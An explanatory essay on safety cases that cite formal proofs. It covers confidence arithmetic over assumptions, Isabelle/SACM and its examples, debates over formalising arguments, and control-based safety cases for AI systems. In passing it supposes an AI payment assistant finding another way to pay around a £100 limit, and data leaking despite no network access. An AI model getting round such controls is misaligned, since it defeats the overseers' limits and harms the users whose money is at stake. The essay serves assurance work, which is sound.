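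Suppose a proof depends on twenty independent assumptions, each 99% likely to hold. They all hold with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the proof guarantees only that the probability of harm is at most about 18%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would require each assumption to be about 99.995% likely to hold.

The real risk may be much lower than 18%, because a failed assumption often does no damage. If only one failure in a hundred led to harm, the risk would be about 0.18%. But the theorem doesn't support the figure of one in a hundred, so the safety case needs separate evidence for it, such as tests of a runtime monitor and its fallback.

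If the assumptions are not independent, the probability that all twenty hold can be anywhere from 80%, if no two ever fail together, to 99%, if they all fail together. Even without knowing how the assumptions depend on each other, engineers can add up the twenty 1% chances of failure and conclude that the probability of at least one failing is at most 20%.

Shared causes of failure therefore make it more likely that all the assumptions hold, but they make backups less useful. Suppose the user also gets a text message about every payment and can block the card, so a large loss requires both the spending limit and the messages to fail. If each fails independently 1% of the time, both fail once in 10,000 times. If they depend on the same server, both could fail once in 100 times.

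In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation for an argument that an AI system would not give hackers dangerous help. One small part of the argument had seven components. To have 95% confidence in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added the doubts. They expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components.

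They point out that supporting the same claim with several arguments instead could help. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is only a 1% chance that both are unsound.

Operating experience can also reduce the doubt that remains after a proof. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, explains that confidence in the absence of faults, combined with a modest period of failure-free operation, can give credible assurance for critical systems. Suppose a proof and its supporting evidence leave a 1% chance of a serious fault, which would cause a failure about once in 1,000 hours. A system with this fault has only a 5% chance of running for 3,000 hours without failing. After 3,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.05%. Without the proof, and starting from even odds, it would still be about 5%. However, a fault that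 causes a failure once in a million hours would almost certainly go unnoticed in a test of this length.

### Tools that join proofs to arguments

A safety case in an ordinary document can keep citing a theorem long after someone has changed the theorem. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that helps prevent this. SACM is an international standard format for assurance cases, the broader family of arguments that includes safety cases. With Isabelle/SACM, people write the argument in the same place as the proofs. A claim in plain English can link to a theorem, and Isabelle reports an error if that theorem is missing or unproved. Authors can also label a claim as "assumed" or as still needing support.

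Their main example is Tokeneer, a system that unlocks a door after checking a card and, if necessary, a fingerprint. They proved three of its security requirements. For the first, the case contains a separate claim that the formal version correctly expresses the English requirement. They labelled this claim "assumed" because only human reviewers can settle it.

Another Tokeneer requirement, about when the door may unlock, shows why this review is needed. Its original formal version uses an operation during which the model's clock never advances. Foster and colleagues point out that a condition on time can then be trivially true.

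The tool's underwater-vehicle study shows how little a single proof may cover. *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a vehicle of under 200 kg that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. A safety controller sits between the operator and the autopilot. It allows 1 m/s in normal operation, slows the vehicle to 0.1 m/s near a stationary obstacle, and switches to collision avoidance if the vehicle is on an unsafe course.

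Isabelle proved automatically that the controller never gets stuck in a state where it can do nothing. This doesn't show that the vehicle avoids collisions. The model assumes that the sensors report the obstacles adequately. The collision-avoidance mode had no specified behaviour because its algorithm was still under development. The researchers also left the controller's 50-millisecond time limit and the vehicle's continuous motion for later work.

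Isabelle also checked the physical units in the model, which prevents errors such as adding metres to seconds. The paper's printed formula for the time of closest approach adds a squared distance to a squared speed. Isabelle would have rejected this, so it is probably a misprint.

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) continues with the same vehicle as its example. Its tool reruns the proofs whenever someone evaluates the safety case, and marks where a proof has failed or a required part of the model has disappeared. In the example, the claim that the vehicle's software had been validated against the formal model still needed support.

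### Should the argument itself be formal?

Isabelle/SACM can check that a cited theorem exists, but people must judge most of the reasoning around it. Rushby has proposed translating as much of that reasoning as possible into symbolic logic, so that a prover can check it too. Experts could then concentrate on the parts that need judgement. An assessor could also remove an assumption and see at once which conclusions no longer follow.

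Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formalising assurance arguments is worth the trouble. He reviewed 20 papers that propose it, and none had substantial evidence of a benefit. He illustrates one problem with an argument about the fictional Desert Bank: banks are next to rivers, and the Desert Bank is a bank, so it is next to a river. A prover accepts this argument because it can't detect that "bank" has two meanings.

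The same mistake can happen when a safety case cites a proof. In the theorem about the £100 limit, "payment" means a request that the service approves, but to the user it means any money that leaves their account. If the case uses "payment" for both, the limit seems to cover payments made with the saved card number as well.

Graydon also looked at an earlier review of three real safety arguments, which had found 45 fallacies. None was of a type that a computer can detect from the argument's logical form alone. The most common fallacy, with 16 instances, was giving the wrong reasons for a claim. For example, someone might add a rule that a program meets its deadlines if it has passed code review and unit tests. A prover would apply this rule even though neither check shows how fast the program runs.

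Formal logic also makes an argument harder to read for managers, mechanical engineers and others who have to use it. Graydon suggests experiments to measure this difficulty and the time that automatic checking would save reviewers. He hopes formalisation will prove useful, and credits Rushby as the only author in the survey to acknowledge that its benefit is still a hypothesis.

Bloomfield and Rushby's later framework, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), avoids some of these problems. It recommends arguments that are mostly deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. These arguments can be in ordinary language. Authors must also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the reasoning behind it, and record how they answered each one.

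Graydon pointed out that making an argument deductive may only move the doubt. For example, "Testers found no other way for the assistant to pay, so there is none" is not deductive. You can make it deductive by starting from "there is no other way to pay", but then you have to justify that premise. Moving the doubt is still useful because it puts the strong premise on the list of assumptions, where an assessor can ask for evidence and give it a probability.

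Bloomfield and Rushby consider the positive case, the objections and the remaining doubts separately instead of reducing confidence to one number, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Simple scores can mislead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one that counts answered defeaters (doubts about the case), so a case that has answered 18 out of 20 scores 18|20. An author could raise this score by adding trivial defeaters and answering them, even if the two still unanswered were serious.

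AI systems could now do much of the translation into logic, which removes part of the effort that worried Graydon, but a person would still have to notice any false premises the systems wrote. It therefore seems sensible for most safety cases to keep the main argument in plain language and formalise the parts that are already mathematical.

### Proofs in AI safety cases

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer can make about an AI system, namely that it is unable to cause serious harm, that controls prevent it from doing so, or that it is trustworthy. Proofs fit best into arguments about controls, because engineers can state precisely what a payment limit or a file permission must do, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of trustworthiness.

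*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the evidence they used into seven types. One type is formal methods, which includes theorem proving. The paper lists 14 studies as clear examples of this type, compared with about 40 for tests and other empirical evidence. It says formal evidence should show that the proof is sound, the tools are reliable and the verified model matches the real system.

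They consider deductive reasoning suitable for fixed rules and controls, but rarely sufficient for behaviour that emerges from training. One of their examples is the argument that an AI system can't leak sensitive data if it has no external network access. Even this argument needs another premise, because a person could copy the data from the system's answers and send it on.

Another example has the weakness Graydon describes. An AI system for evaluating documents is judged safe because it has an approved risk classification, passes over 95% of its fairness and robustness tests, restricts who can change it, and logs incidents within 24 hours. That conclusion follows only if these four conditions are enough for safety, which is the premise that most needs evidence.

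Lee and colleagues compare worked safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and these do not appear to rest on machine-checked proofs. A template about cyberattacks relies on tests of what the model can do, and a sketch about controlling AI agents on tests of the controls. A case about preventing misuse combines threat models, simulated attacks and plans for responding to incidents. They stopped collecting papers in August 2025, before AI systems began writing very large software proofs, so newer cases may look different.

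It would be easiest to add a proof about the software around the model, such as a sandbox that blocks access to certain files, and keep using tests for claims about the agent's behaviour.

### Who carries the burden?

In established safety engineering, the developer usually has to make the safety case. A 2007 British defence standard that Graydon cites required contractors to maintain the case throughout the contract and to provide more evidence for riskier and less familiar systems. This is a sensible starting point for AI too, since the developer knows the system best and can change it if the evidence is poor.

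Developers are likely to overlook their own mistakes, so the aircraft software standard DO-178C requires some checks to be independent of the person who did the work. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives for the most critical software, 33 of which require this independence. For the least critical of the four levels he lists, he counts 26 objectives, 5 of which require it. Barrett and colleagues note that no such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. The paper recommends bringing in outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws in the safety case.

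An assessor who can rerun the proof can spend most of their time on the specification and assumptions. Evidence for those may have to come from several people. In the payment example, the operator can show which other accounts the assistant can access, but the developer can't.

A regulator or another accountable body then has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. It also has to decide who carries the burden of proof when nobody has good evidence about an assumption. With twenty assumptions, this choice could matter more than the quality of the proof. If the developer carries the burden, the system stays out of use until someone supplies the evidence, but if the regulator carries it, the system can stay in use until someone shows that the assumption is false.

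### Is the proof about the deployed system?

A developer could publish a correct proof and install a different program, either deliberately or by accident. For software, an outsider with enough access can check this in four steps:

1. Rerun the proof, preferably with a second, independent checker.
2. Read the theorem and its definitions to see which program and property it covers.
3. Calculate a cryptographic hash of that program, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the installed program.
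4. Confirm that the computer is really running the installed program. Some computers have a security chip that can sign the hash of the software they load.

These checks are easiest if the proof is about the compiled program, since a proof about source code also relies on the compiler. The security chip becomes part of the trusted base. The checks don't cover physical parts such as brakes, which can't be hashed, so somebody has to measure how well those parts work.

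An AI model's weights can be hashed too, but a customer who uses the model over the internet can't see which weights produced an answer. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build applications on models that another company can update without notice. An independent assessor with access to the servers could check the weights and publish the result.

The £100 theorem stays valid whichever model the assistant uses, but a new model may be better at finding another way to pay.

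### When to reopen the case

Anything that weakens the evidence for a claim should reopen that part of the safety case, even if the proved program hasn't changed. For example, a new tool could give the assistant access to another account while the payment service's proof still succeeds.

A bug in the prover is also a reason to review a safety case. After the Lean bug of July 2026, anyone whose safety case relied on a Lean proof should have rechecked the proof with the corrected version. If the proof still passed, the rest of the case could stay as it was.

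After an accident, investigators can use the list of claims to decide where to look. If the assistant spends £150, either a claim in the table is false or the table left something out. A near miss can give the same information without the loss, for instance if a tester finds the saved card number before the assistant uses it.

AI safety cases seldom include this kind of follow-up. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and decisions during operation. Tools such as the one by Wei and colleagues can evaluate parts of a case automatically while a system runs, but the operator still has to decide in advance which results would stop the system and who may restart it.
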